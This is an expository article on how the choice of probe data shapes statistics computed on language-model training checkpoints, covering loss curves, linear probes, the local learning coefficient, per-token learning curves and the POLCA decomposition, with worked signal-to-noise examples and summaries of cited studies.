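# Choosing probe datasets for computing checkpoint statistics of language models

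## What is measured when a statistic is computed on a checkpoint?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Training starts with random weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, and adjusts them over many thousands of small steps. Each step makes the tokens in one batch of text slightly more probable. Most changes in the model are gradual, but some are sudden. For example, a model that could not continue a repeated phrase can do so a few thousand steps later. To find such changes, researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, compute a statistic on each one and plot it against the training step. The statistic nearly always depends on some text as well as on the model, so a different choice of text can give a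 different plot.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, which *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) defines formally as the complete set of parameters after *t* optimizer updates. Its checkpoints fall at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. They are closer together at the start because behaviour changes fastest early in training and storage is expensive. The spacing limits later analysis, since a change that starts and finishes between two saved steps shows up only as a difference between those two checkpoints. Some developers publish their checkpoints along with the finished model. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 for one open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which saves at least one every 1,000 steps.

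The simplest number to compute on a checkpoint is its loss. The per-token loss at one position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model that gives equal probability to all 5,000 tokens of a small vocabulary has a loss of 8.5 nats at every position. The model's loss on a text is the average of the per-token losses over many positions.

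During training, the text comes from the pretraining mixture, a weighted blend of sources. For example, the Pile, a public collection used to train several of the small models in this literature, combines web pages, code, legal documents, scientific papers and other sources. Researchers can measure a checkpoint on other text. The probe set is the finite collection of text used for the measurement, and the probe distribution is the distribution it comes from.

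A transition is a change in the model that is fast compared with the training around it, and a stage is the period between two transitions. How fast a change looks depends partly on the plot's axis. Training plots often use a logarithmic step axis, which compresses the late steps and can make a slow change look abrupt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks in vocabulary statistics on a linear step axis too, so the logarithmic scale cannot account for all of them.

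### One argument moves, the other stays fixed

Write *w*ₜ for the weights at step *t* and *q* for the probe distribution. A checkpoint statistic is then a function of two arguments, *S*(*w*ₜ, *q*). For the loss it is

*L*(*w*ₜ, *q*) = the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*ₜ) over contexts *x* and next tokens *y* drawn from *q*.

In practice, a finite probe set stands in for *q*, so the average over it is an estimate. A curve over training varies the checkpoint and holds the probe distribution fixed. Another probe distribution would give another curve for the same checkpoints. If a curve is flat between two steps, *S* did not change on that text, but the weights may have changed a lot, and the curve for some other text may change sharply between the same two steps.

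Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, write the loss as ℓ(*w*; *q*), where *w* is the weights and *q* is the data distribution, but drop the *q* whenever it is the pretraining distribution. The shorthand is sensible, but it makes it easy to forget that the loss depends on the choice of data as well as the weights.

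An experiment on a released model shows how much the second argument can matter. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, took 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, at every thousandth step from 0 to 36,000. The statistic was the accuracy of a linear probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (and, despite the name, nothing to do with a probe set). Its task was to tell apart the two sides of a sentence pair. Reblitz-Richardson trained the classifiers in the same way on four sets of pairs, so that only the data differed:

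- Pairs in which one word carries the moral weight ("betrayed" against "greeted") had their onset at step 1,000.
- Pairs that differ in sentiment had it at step 2,000.
- Pairs whose moral sense depends on the combination of several mild words had it at about step 5,000, with a range of 4,000 to 7,000 across four seeds.
- Pairs that differ in grammaticality had it at step 6,000.

The order of the last two is uncertain, given that range. The gap between the first and the third is harder to dismiss, and it changes what a researcher would conclude about the model. A researcher with only the first dataset would date "moral representation" to step 1,000, but Reblitz-Richardson takes that date to show how soon morally loaded vocabulary becomes separable from neutral vocabulary. Accuracy on the first dataset reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there for the remaining 32,000 steps.

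### What each kind of statistic needs from the data

Checkpoint statistics differ in how much they ask of a probe set, and it helps to sort them that way.

| Kind of statistic | What it needs besides the weights |
|---|---|
| Losses and accuracies | Text; for an accuracy, also items with a known right answer |
| Linear probes on activations | Labelled examples to train the classifier and others to test it |
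| Geometric measures, such as the local learning coefficient | Text on which to compute the loss at many nearby settings of the weights |
| Response measures, such as susceptibilities | A baseline distribution and at least one shift away from it |
| Weight-only measures, such as norms and singular values | Nothing |

An accuracy can be computed from losses. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* tests a model's grammar on pairs of sentences, and counts the model as correct when the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss.

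Linear probes have been used this way for some time. *Probing Across Time* (2021) applied them to successive checkpoints of RoBERTa, an earlier kind of language model, which had to be pretrained from scratch to get the checkpoints. Linear probes do not always show a jump where another statistic does. For the open model Pythia-6.9B, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that memorization rose abruptly and then levelled off, while a linear probe for the truth of the surrounding context improved steadily over the same checkpoints. So whether training contains a transition can depend on the choice of *S* as well as *q*.

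Some summaries of activations need text but no labels. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracks two that describe how widely a model's activations spread over the available directions. It finds the same three phases on different datasets in Pythia models and in OLMo-2 1B. Curves therefore don't necessarily change shape with the probe set, so this is something to check for each statistic.

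The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the shape of the loss around a checkpoint. To estimate it, one randomly perturbs the weights, keeping them close to their starting values and favouring low loss, and records the average rise in loss. If many directions of change leave the loss unchanged, the rise is small and the LLC is low, and mathematicians call the point degenerate. Roughly, the LLC counts the directions in weight space that affect the loss on the probe dataset, so it depends on that dataset as well as on the checkpoint. For example, a direction that affects only the prediction of computer code does not count when the probe set is all poetry.

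Response measures quantify how properties of a model depend on the data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a susceptibility as the first-order response of some quantity in the model to a small shift in the data, such as towards more code from GitHub. The quantity might be the loss as it depends on one attention head, a component that moves information between token positions. The paper uses "probe set" to mean a list of distributions to shift towards, not a collection of text. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibilities over training in a small model.

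Weight-only measures require no probe text, but they can miss what a model learns. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) took pretrained models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and trained them further on mathematics, instructions, code or general text. Further training on mathematics markedly raised mathematical accuracy but hardly changed the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. Putting the old singular values back into the newly trained model did not change its quality. The adaptation was in the singular vectors, the directions of the stretching, which a plot of singular values leaves out. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the spectrum of the weights changes little after pretraining, so little that it can be used to identify which base model a descendant came from.

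Borodin and colleagues also report that matrix norms peaked at around 100 billion tokens of pretraining. They compared separate runs of 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, rather than checkpoints from a single run, so schedule length varies along with the amount of data.

### A 3-million-parameter model and its five stages

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a transformer small enough to examine at almost every point in training. It has 3,355,016 weights and two layers of eight attention heads each, without the feed-forward layers of ordinary language models. Earlier work had found that models of this design form induction heads, which continue a sequence seen earlier in the context, so the team knew to expect at least one transition.

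The model was trained for 50,000 steps, making one pass through about 5 billion tokens from a filtered subset of the Pile. The team saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, 5,000 in all, and used every tenth checkpoint for most of the analysis. They cut the vocabulary from 50,000 tokens to 5,000 to keep the model small. They suspect that this sharpened the plateau at the end of the first stage, because a small vocabulary makes each pair of adjacent tokens more common.

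They computed two main curves, the loss on held-out text and the LLC. For the LLC, they set aside a million lines of the same filtered Pile, separate from the 10 million lines reserved for training, so the estimates used text that the model had not trained on but that followed the same distribution. They also reset the random seed before each estimate, which held the second argument fixed because every checkpoint was evaluated on the same batches with the same injected noise.

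To divide training into stages, they fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and placed boundaries at the steps where its slope against the logarithm of the step was zero or nearly zero. The curve is therefore level at each boundary, and rapid changes happen within stages. This gave five stages, LM1 to LM5.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What the model acquired |
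|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Statistics of adjacent token pairs (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing specific; the model converges |

The loss fell in every stage, but the boundaries between LM2, LM3 and LM4 are hard to see from its overall pace. Based on the figures in the table, it dropped by an average of 0.40 to 0.47 nats per doubling of the step count in each of these stages. Over the same three stages, the LLC rose, fell and rose again. The loss does have a bump after the LLC's fall, but it is hard to spot without knowing where to look.

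Hoogland and colleagues say that the stage boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice between *t* and log *t*, and the tolerance for what counts as level. But when they repeated the training with five seeds, they found LM1 to LM4 every time, though LM5 split further in three of the runs. This is decent evidence for the first four stages in this architecture on this data, and they do not claim that other transformers develop in the same way.

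The LLC curve shows when the LLC changed and in which direction, but not what the model learned. For the last column of the table, the team needed other measurements, most of which required other data. For LM1, they counted how often each token follows each other token in the training text and compared the model's predictions with the counts. The match was closest at about step 900. For LM2, they zeroed the weights that encode a token's position, which had no noticeable effect on validation loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards. They also took 1,000 common token sequences of each length from GPT-2's vocabulary and compared the loss on their final tokens with the loss on ordinary text at the same position. For LM3 and LM4, they generated sequences of random tokens, some with a planted repeat, and recorded where each head attended. Finally, they used ordinary text to measure the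 loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, which fell during LM4 as the model began to use long contexts.

The team computed one of the measures from the weight matrices alone, without data. It shows how much each second-layer head draws on a first-layer head's output. The heads that later became induction heads began to connect with the first layer near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed.

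Hoogland and colleagues located the boundaries of the five stages with ordinary pretraining text, which required no guess about what the model would learn. They then interpreted the stages using bigram counts, lists of common sequences and random tokens with planted repeats, each of which reflects a guess about a particular skill. A change that matters only for text that is rare in the Pile would barely move an average over the Pile, and they expect only "macroscopic" changes to stand out in the LLC curve. The purpose-built data can confirm only skills that someone thought to test.

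The tests show previous-token heads forming during LM3, but they do not explain why the LLC falls in that stage. The team mentions interaction between heads as a possible cause and leaves the question open. A one-layer version of the model also showed a drop in the LLC, which the team did not investigate closely. The drop followed the first boundary on the one-layer LLC curve, at about step 400. The bigram, position and common-sequence measures all turned at step 900, exactly as in the two-layer model, but in the one-layer model that step was the second boundary.

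## How does averaging over a probe set hide a transition, and what do finer curves recover?

A probe set usually contains thousands of tokens, and a loss curve averages their losses into one number per checkpoint. Suppose that between two checkpoints a model learns a skill, such as closing brackets, that lowers the loss by *d* nats on each of a fraction *p* of the tokens in the probe set. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by *p* × *d* nats.

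If the loss falls by *d* = 0.5 nats on a fraction *p* = 0.01 of the tokens, the average loss falls by 0.005 nats. That is easy to miss, even though the change is big for the affected tokens, each of which the model now gives about 1.65 times its earlier probability. In the 3-million-parameter model of Hoogland and colleagues, the average loss fell by 0.40 nats, 80 times as much, during the stage in which induction heads formed.

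Whether anyone can see a fall of 0.005 nats depends on the noise. The loss on a single token moves up and down between checkpoints for many reasons that have nothing to do with the skill. Call the standard deviation of these movements *s*, and suppose that the tokens move independently. (Tokens from the same document don't, which makes the real noise larger.) The average over *N* tokens then has a standard error of *s*/√*N*, so the ratio of signal to noise on the whole set is

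*p* · *d* · √*N* / *s*.

If a researcher could pick out the affected tokens, only *pN* would remain, but their average would fall by the full *d*. The standard error would be *s*/√(*pN*), and the ratio would be

*d* · √(*pN*) / *s*.

This is 1/√*p* times the ratio for the whole set. Leaving out the other tokens makes the signal 1/*p* times larger and the noise only 1/√*p* times larger. Here is the calculation for 10,000 tokens with *s* = 0.5:

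| | Whole probe set | Affected tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 10,000 | 100 |
| Average fall in loss (nats) | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Standard error (nats) | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1 | 10 |

Without the split, it would take a million tokens to reach a ratio of 10.

The split can be quite rough. Suppose the researcher's subset contains a share *r* of all the affected tokens (its recall), and a share *u* of the subset's tokens are affected (its purity). The same calculation gives a gain of √(*u* · *r* / *p*) over the whole set. In the example, a subset that misses half of the affected tokens, and half of whose tokens are irrelevant, still raises the ratio from 1 to 5. But the researcher needs some idea of which tokens belong together, and the methods below differ mainly in where that idea comes from.

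### Staggered steps and opposite movements

A model acquires many skills during training, and each one lowers the average by its own *p* × *d* at its own time. These small steps add up to a slope, which hides how abrupt each step was. The slope's steepness depends on how many skills the model is acquiring and how much each one lowers the average. A bump appears in the average only if one skill affects a lot of text or the model acquires many skills at once.

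Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, constructed a clean example from 64 small tasks. In each task, the input is a string of random bits, and the network has to learn which two bits matter and report whether they match. Some tasks came up much more often than others, and the common ones tended to be learned earlier (the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80). The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped sharply, but the weighted average of the 64 losses declined smoothly, with a transition 22.6 times as wide as the median task's.

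If a change in the model lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, the two effects can partly or completely cancel in the average. A bigger probe set reduces noise but doesn't prevent this cancellation. To see the transition, the researcher has to plot the two groups separately, or plot the spread of the token changes along with their mean.

A change in behaviour can also leave the scores unchanged because the old and new behaviours give the same answers on the probe set. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a likely case in two families of large open models, OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). Their performance on common datasets was stable across pretraining, but on tests where two behaviours give different answers, the models switched back and forth between them. One test flips the labels of eight sentiment and topic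 datasets, so that the associations a model has memorized lead to one answer and the examples in its prompt lead to another. With the usual labels, both lead to the same answer, which would explain why the switching did not show up on common datasets. Not all the changes were improvements. Of two OLMo 3 32B checkpoints that the team selected for comparison, the one at 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalized better than the one at 4.9 trillion.

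### Splitting by domain

The easiest split is by the source of the text, because most collections label it. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for this purpose, measures how well a model predicts English text and code from many separate domains.

Some teams assemble their own domain sets. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) evaluates the open model OLMoE on mathematics, code, commonsense and scientific text, with 10,000 pretraining examples and 10,000 test examples for each domain. For the scientific set, the team kept only pretraining text that matched the keyword "Organic Chemistry", to resemble the college chemistry questions in the test. This choice is reasonable, but a "science" curve computed on that pretraining text covers only organic chemistry.

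*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) uses tests generated automatically from a domain's own texts. On 50 evenly spaced checkpoints from OLMo 2's first 4 trillion training tokens, scores for the domain "Physics and Society" levelled off much more gradually than multiple-choice scores. The paper also describes training Llama 2 7B further on one domain after another. In that experiment, perplexity did not reliably track what the model had learned about the target domain, artificial intelligence, so average loss on a domain's text can be a poor guide even to what a model has learned about that domain.

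The formula for rough splits shows when dividing by domain will help. In the earlier example, the whole set of 10,000 tokens had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Suppose we divide it into ten domains of 1,000 tokens. If all 100 affected tokens are in one domain, the ratio for that domain's curve rises to about 3.2. If each domain has 10 of them, the ratio for every curve falls to about 0.3. Many skills are spread across domains in this second way. For example, a verb has to agree with its subject in a legal document as much as in a novel.

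In *Paloma*, average loss differs between domains of toxic text, but the difference seems to come more from how models handle very short and very long contexts than from the kind of toxicity. The paper recommends that researchers often break loss down by specific strings instead of averaging over all the text in a domain.

### One curve per token

At the limit, every token gets its own curve. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, did this for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics, code and other text. They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation set at successive checkpoints and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

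ℓᵢ(*t*) ≈ ℓᵢ(after) + Δᵢ · [1 − σ(λᵢ(*t* − τᵢ))], with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

For token *i*, τᵢ is the middle of the fall in loss, which the team calls the learning time, Δᵢ is the size of the fall, and λᵢ is its sharpness. The team then replaced each token's own pulse of improvement with a single average pulse and kept only the learning times. This reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell, so the slope of the smooth loss curve is, to a good approximation, a blurred histogram of learning times.

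The learning times also suggest how to group tokens. On average, tokens from books, papers and general web text were learned early, mathematics in the middle, and code last. Common tokens were learned before rare ones, and tokens that a model can predict from a short context before those that need a long one. The average pulse had nearly the same shape in all seven text categories compared, so domains differed mainly in timing.

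The evidence that individual tokens change abruptly is weaker. A sigmoid with a small λ is a gentle slope, so a close fit does not show that the loss on a token fell suddenly. Each token also gets only one sigmoid, which cannot represent two separate steps. The 50 published example curves show clear drops at points throughout training, but they were selected for their high signal. Three runs with different seeds provide better evidence, because the loss on the same tokens fell at similar times in each run, although these too were representative cases and not a full count.

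Noise is severe for single tokens. In the worked example, one affected token has a signal-to-noise ratio of *d*/*s* = 1 between two checkpoints, no better than the undivided set of 10,000. Fitting a curve reduces the effect of this noise by using many checkpoints on either side of the fall. Another solution is to keep the tokens separate but summarize them with a statistic other than their mean.

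In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) recorded the log-probabilities that more than 1,400 checkpoints, including those of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, gave to about 78,000 words. The words came from web sentences that were not in the models' training data. They then correlated these values with *n*-gram log-probabilities, which depend only on how often a word follows the previous *n* − 1 words in the training text. The correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on for longer sequences. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. The order was the same for transformers and two other architectures, and it varied little between seeds. A curve of the average loss on the same words would show this succession as a single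 decline.

### Why a loss curve might consist of steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory of how steps add up to a smooth curve. They propose that knowledge comes in indivisible units, or quanta, such as a fact or an algorithm, which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first. The theory also assumes that the frequencies with which text uses the quanta follow a power law, so that the *k*-th most common one helps with a fraction

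*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(α+1)

of tokens, where α is a positive constant. Suppose that each token depends on one quantum, and that learning it lowers the token's loss from *b* to *a*. The arrival of quantum *k* then lowers the average by *p*ₖ(*b* − *a*), which is *p* × *d* again. After *n* quanta, the loss that remains to be removed is (*b* − *a*) times the sum of *p*ₖ over all *k* greater than *n*. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

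*L*ₙ − *L*∞ ∝ *n*^−α.

The average is a smooth power law, although every contribution to it is a jump. Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The tasks are similar to those of Minniti and colleagues, except that each depends on three bits. The loss on each task dropped after a plateau, and the average loss followed a power law.

The theory can also be used to estimate how fast *p* shrinks. For Pythia models of increasing size, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.083. If the frequencies followed the formula exactly with this value, the hundredth most common skill would affect about one token in 1,850 and the thousandth about one in 22,000. A probe set of 10,000 ordinary tokens would contain about five tokens for the hundredth skill and probably none for the thousandth.

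It is not clear how well real language models fit the theory. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also tried to find quanta in the smallest Pythia model by clustering 10,000 tokens by the gradients of their losses. Many of the clusters made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. Cluster sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this is weak support for the theory.

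The theory is less accurate about timing, which matters more than final loss for checkpoint statistics. It assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the scaling exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published results. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers have to discover quanta after the fact, that these quanta often do not correspond to recognizable skills, and that the theory mostly ignores dependencies between quanta.

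Even the loss on a single token may depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens from the Pile across Pythia models of different sizes, rather than across checkpoints of one model. They call tokens whose loss dropped at one size monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. The loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, and they call these tokens polygenic because several skills seem to contribute. They had only one run per size and could not rule out that some of the sharp drops were noise.

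Minniti and colleagues show how the loss on a token that requires two skills changes during training. They built 32 tasks, each combining a private parity with one that all the tasks share. The answer is 0 if both parities are 1, and otherwise it is 1. A network that has learned only the private parity can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0 but does no better than chance when it is 1, so its loss averages half a bit. The loss on one task paused at almost exactly this level, then fell again when the network learned the shared parity.

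The steps are still visible with two skills, but with ten, the curve for a single token would hide them just as the curve for the whole probe set does, and dividing the text further could not help.

### POLCA: splitting each token's loss by direction

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore further divide the loss on each token according to how the weights moved. They use a three-step method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation).

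**Choosing a basis.** A model's weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves the point. Any movement is a sum of movements along perpendicular directions, and POLCA tries to find a few dozen directions that matter. At regular intervals in training, it computes the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of second derivatives, on a sample of training data. After excluding the directions it already has, it adds the one along which the loss curves most steeply. Some steep directions reflect only oscillation of the weights, so the team discards any direction along which the average loss rises over training.

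**Decomposing the loss.** For each token *x*, each direction *b* and each pair of successive checkpoints, POLCA estimates how much of the change in the token's loss comes from movement along *b*. To a first approximation, this is the slope of the token's loss along *b* times the distance moved along *b*:

⟨*b*, ∇*L*(*x*; *w*ₜ)⟩ · ⟨*b*, *w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ⟩.

The full method adds a curvature correction, which makes little difference in practice. The running total of these changes is the token's projected loss for that direction. A token that needs two skills can now have steps at different times in different directions.

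**Clustering the curves.** For each direction, the team removes the tokens whose projected loss rises and groups the rest by the shape of their curves. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, leaves outliers ungrouped. A token can be in different groups for different directions. The researcher doesn't specify a skill to look for, but someone has to work out afterwards what the tokens in a group have in common.

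The first test of POLCA used a problem with known skills. A three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters was trained to add two 3-digit numbers, and the test followed the 5,000 output digits of 1,250 held-out sums. The known skills include producing the digit for a given column and carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Clustering ordinary loss curves produced groups that matched the columns fairly well but not the carries, and the purest carry group contained 51% carries. A group with nothing in common except its column would do about as well, because with random digits a carry reaches the tens column 45% of the time and the hundreds column 49.5%. With POLCA, the purest group contained 97% carries.

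| Curves in the clustering | Purity of best carry group | Recall of that group | Groups with a late break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Loss change along single weights (LCA) | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with Hessian directions | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |

LCA is the older method that POLCA builds on. Here, LCA used the 50 weights that were largest at the end of training. Recall excludes the tokens that HDBSCAN marked as outliers.

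There is reason to discount the 0.973 somewhat, because it is the best group from as many as 50 directions, while ordinary loss had only one clustering to choose from. The team also picked the clustering settings and the type of basis because they worked best on this arithmetic task. More attempts cannot be the whole explanation, though, because LCA also had 50 and reached only 0.792. Random directions gave a purity of 0.902, so most of the improvement seems to come from splitting by direction at all, and less from using Hessian directions, which take a lot of compute.

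The Hessian matters much more for late breaks, in the last column. These are breaks after step 1,000, when the average loss has flattened. To date a break in a curve *f*, Kangaslahti and colleagues use a formula that also appears in Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. It picks the step *t* that maximizes

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. In other words, it finds where the slope increases most. (For a falling curve one has to reverse the sign, or the formula marks the end of the drop instead of the beginning.) Every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere, so the formula returns a step even when the curve is smooth. The 35.5% therefore shows that many bends came late, but not that they were sharp. For that one has to look at the curves themselves.

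In the second experiment, the team trained another three-layer transformer, with 40 million parameters, on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 validation tokens every 200 steps. They discarded 4 of 30 directions because the average loss rose. To describe the groups in the other 26, they tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three before it. A group got a simple label if one or two tags at one of these positions covered at least 70% of its members. At least one group got a simple label in 22 of the 26 directions.

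Some of the groups are quite specific. One consists of places where the next word is "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its projected loss has an apparent break while its ordinary loss is smooth. Two other groups were nouns in apposition, as in "Paris, the capital", and nouns in similar positions that were not in apposition, such as items in a list. Along another direction, when the projected loss fell for one of these two groups, it rose for the other, and the falls were generally larger. Averaging over both groups would partly cancel these changes.

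The Wikipedia result is harder to judge than the arithmetic one because there is no answer key. English grammar makes some parts of speech very common after others, so some groups would get a simple label by chance, and 22 out of 26 means little unless we know how many would. The team also refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each group. The groups are still good suggestions for what to test next. A researcher could build a new probe set from one of them and follow it in a different run.

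POLCA also takes a lot of compute, because it needs gradients for every token at every checkpoint, and Hessian directions are demanding to compute for large models. The checkpoints have to be close together. In the arithmetic experiment they were 20 steps apart according to the paper's text and 5 according to its table of settings, whereas developers of large open models may save one every 1,000 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect wider spacing to weaken the signal, and they have not tried the method on anything larger than the 40-million-parameter model. Based on the purity results, they think directions that take less compute would work nearly as well, but random directions found very few late breaks.

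The basis also depends on the data used to compute the Hessian, which was 1,250 training examples for arithmetic and 1,000 for Wikipedia. If a skill is rare in that sample, its direction may have too little curvature to be included in the basis, even when the probe set has many tokens that need the skill. A POLCA plot therefore involves two choices of text, one for the directions and one for the curves.

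A step along one direction may not be a transition of the model. The projected losses for a full set of directions add up approximately to the actual loss, so a sudden fall along one direction can coincide with a rise along another that leaves the model's prediction for that token almost unchanged. The direction along which the model implements a skill may also rotate during training, making a gradual change look sudden when measured along a fixed line. A step in projected loss is evidence that the weights moved in a way that matters for a group of tokens. Before calling it a transition, one would want to see a change in what the model can do and, ideally, to show that blocking the movement prevents that change.

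### One visible drop with two transitions inside

Chen and colleagues had done something close to this two years earlier, starting from a drop that was already visible in the average loss. They trained BERT, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides, with three seeds. In every run the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Someone who saw only the loss curve would probably count this as a single transition.

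They tracked two other statistics on the same checkpoints, each with its own probe set. One measures whether attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They computed it on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal* that linguists had annotated with the correct links. The other is accuracy on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The attention statistic spiked at the start of the drop in loss and then levelled off. The break in BLiMP accuracy came later, while the loss was still falling. The average loss had merged two changes that came close together, one in the model's internal structure and one in its behaviour.

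Chen and colleagues still found such breaks when they repeated the analysis with continuous measures. This is evidence against the common objection that accuracy exaggerates the breaks because it scores each answer as right or wrong, which makes gradual progress look like a jump.

The order of the two breaks suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern but does not prove it, and across seeds the strength of the pattern did not correlate with the model's abilities. Adding a training-loss penalty for attention between grammatically related words suppressed the pattern throughout training, and the break in BLiMP accuracy did not appear. This is much stronger evidence than the order of the breaks, although the penalty also worsened the model's general predictions, so it may have damaged more than grammar.

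With the same penalty, the loss also had an early break at around 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that competes with the attention pattern. In their interpretation, the model learns this strategy later and less effectively in normal training. A model trained with the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps did better than the normal one for some time after both had passed their grammatical breaks, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

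## Should the probe data match the pretraining mixture?

Splitting a probe set more finely can only reveal changes that affect some text in the set, so the source of the text matters. Text that matches the pretraining mixture is a sensible default because it measures how well the model does its training task, and it will reveal any change that greatly affects that performance. But two models can predict such text equally well while following different rules, and then only text from outside the mixture can distinguish them.

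### Four sources of text

| Source of the probe set | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Text the model has already trained on | How well does the model fit, or remember, this particular text? |
| Unseen text from the same mixture (held-out text) | How well does the model predict the kind of text it trains on? |
| The same mixture with different weights | How well would it predict a blend with, say, more code? |
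| Text from outside the mixture (out-of-distribution text) | What does the model do where training gave it little guidance? |

Comparing curves from two probe datasets helps to identify what changed in a transition. If the loss drops on seen text but not on held-out text, the model is probably memorizing. If it drops on a blend with a lot of code but not on the ordinary blend, the model has probably improved at code, and the ordinary blend contains too little code to show it. If accuracy jumps on out-of-distribution text while the held-out loss stays flat, the model has probably changed how it handles unfamiliar text without changing its predictions on familiar text. If the loss drops on held-out text but not on out-of-distribution text, that suggests the model learned a skill that the out-of-distribution text doesn't require.

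Held-out text has to go through the same preparation as the training text. *OLMo* (2024) lists the steps for Dolma, the dataset used to train the first OLMo models: filtering by language, quality and content, then deduplicating, mixing sources and tokenizing. A fresh sample of unfiltered web pages is out of distribution, even though the model trained mostly on web pages. It is safer to set aside part of the prepared data before training, as Hoogland and colleagues did.

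### Why seen and unseen text usually have the same loss

Most large models are trained for roughly one pass over their data, so each batch is new to the model when it arrives. The weights *w*ₜ depend only on earlier batches, so the average loss on the new batch, recorded before the update, is an unbiased estimate of *L*(*w*ₜ, *q*). The training loss in a single-pass run is therefore a held-out loss, with the noise of a single batch.

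The update then turns the batch into seen text, but this makes little difference. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate η and a batch of *B* sequences, the loss on a sequence *x* in the batch changes by about

−(η/*B*) · Σ ⟨*g*ₓ, *g*_z⟩,

where *g*_z is the gradient of the loss on sequence *z* and the sum runs over the batch. Only the term with *z* = *x* comes from training on *x* itself. The other *B* − 1 terms are the sort of help that an unseen sequence also gets. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had 1,024 sequences per batch, and later updates can undo the small advantage that *x* gained.

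These small advantages add up when training text is repeated. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained models for about 14 passes over a set of Wikipedia articles, and one model ended with a loss of 3.39 on training text and 3.52 on validation text. The gap of 0.13 is small compared with either loss, but it matters when looking for rare skills because it is 26 times the 0.005-nat fall in the earlier worked example.

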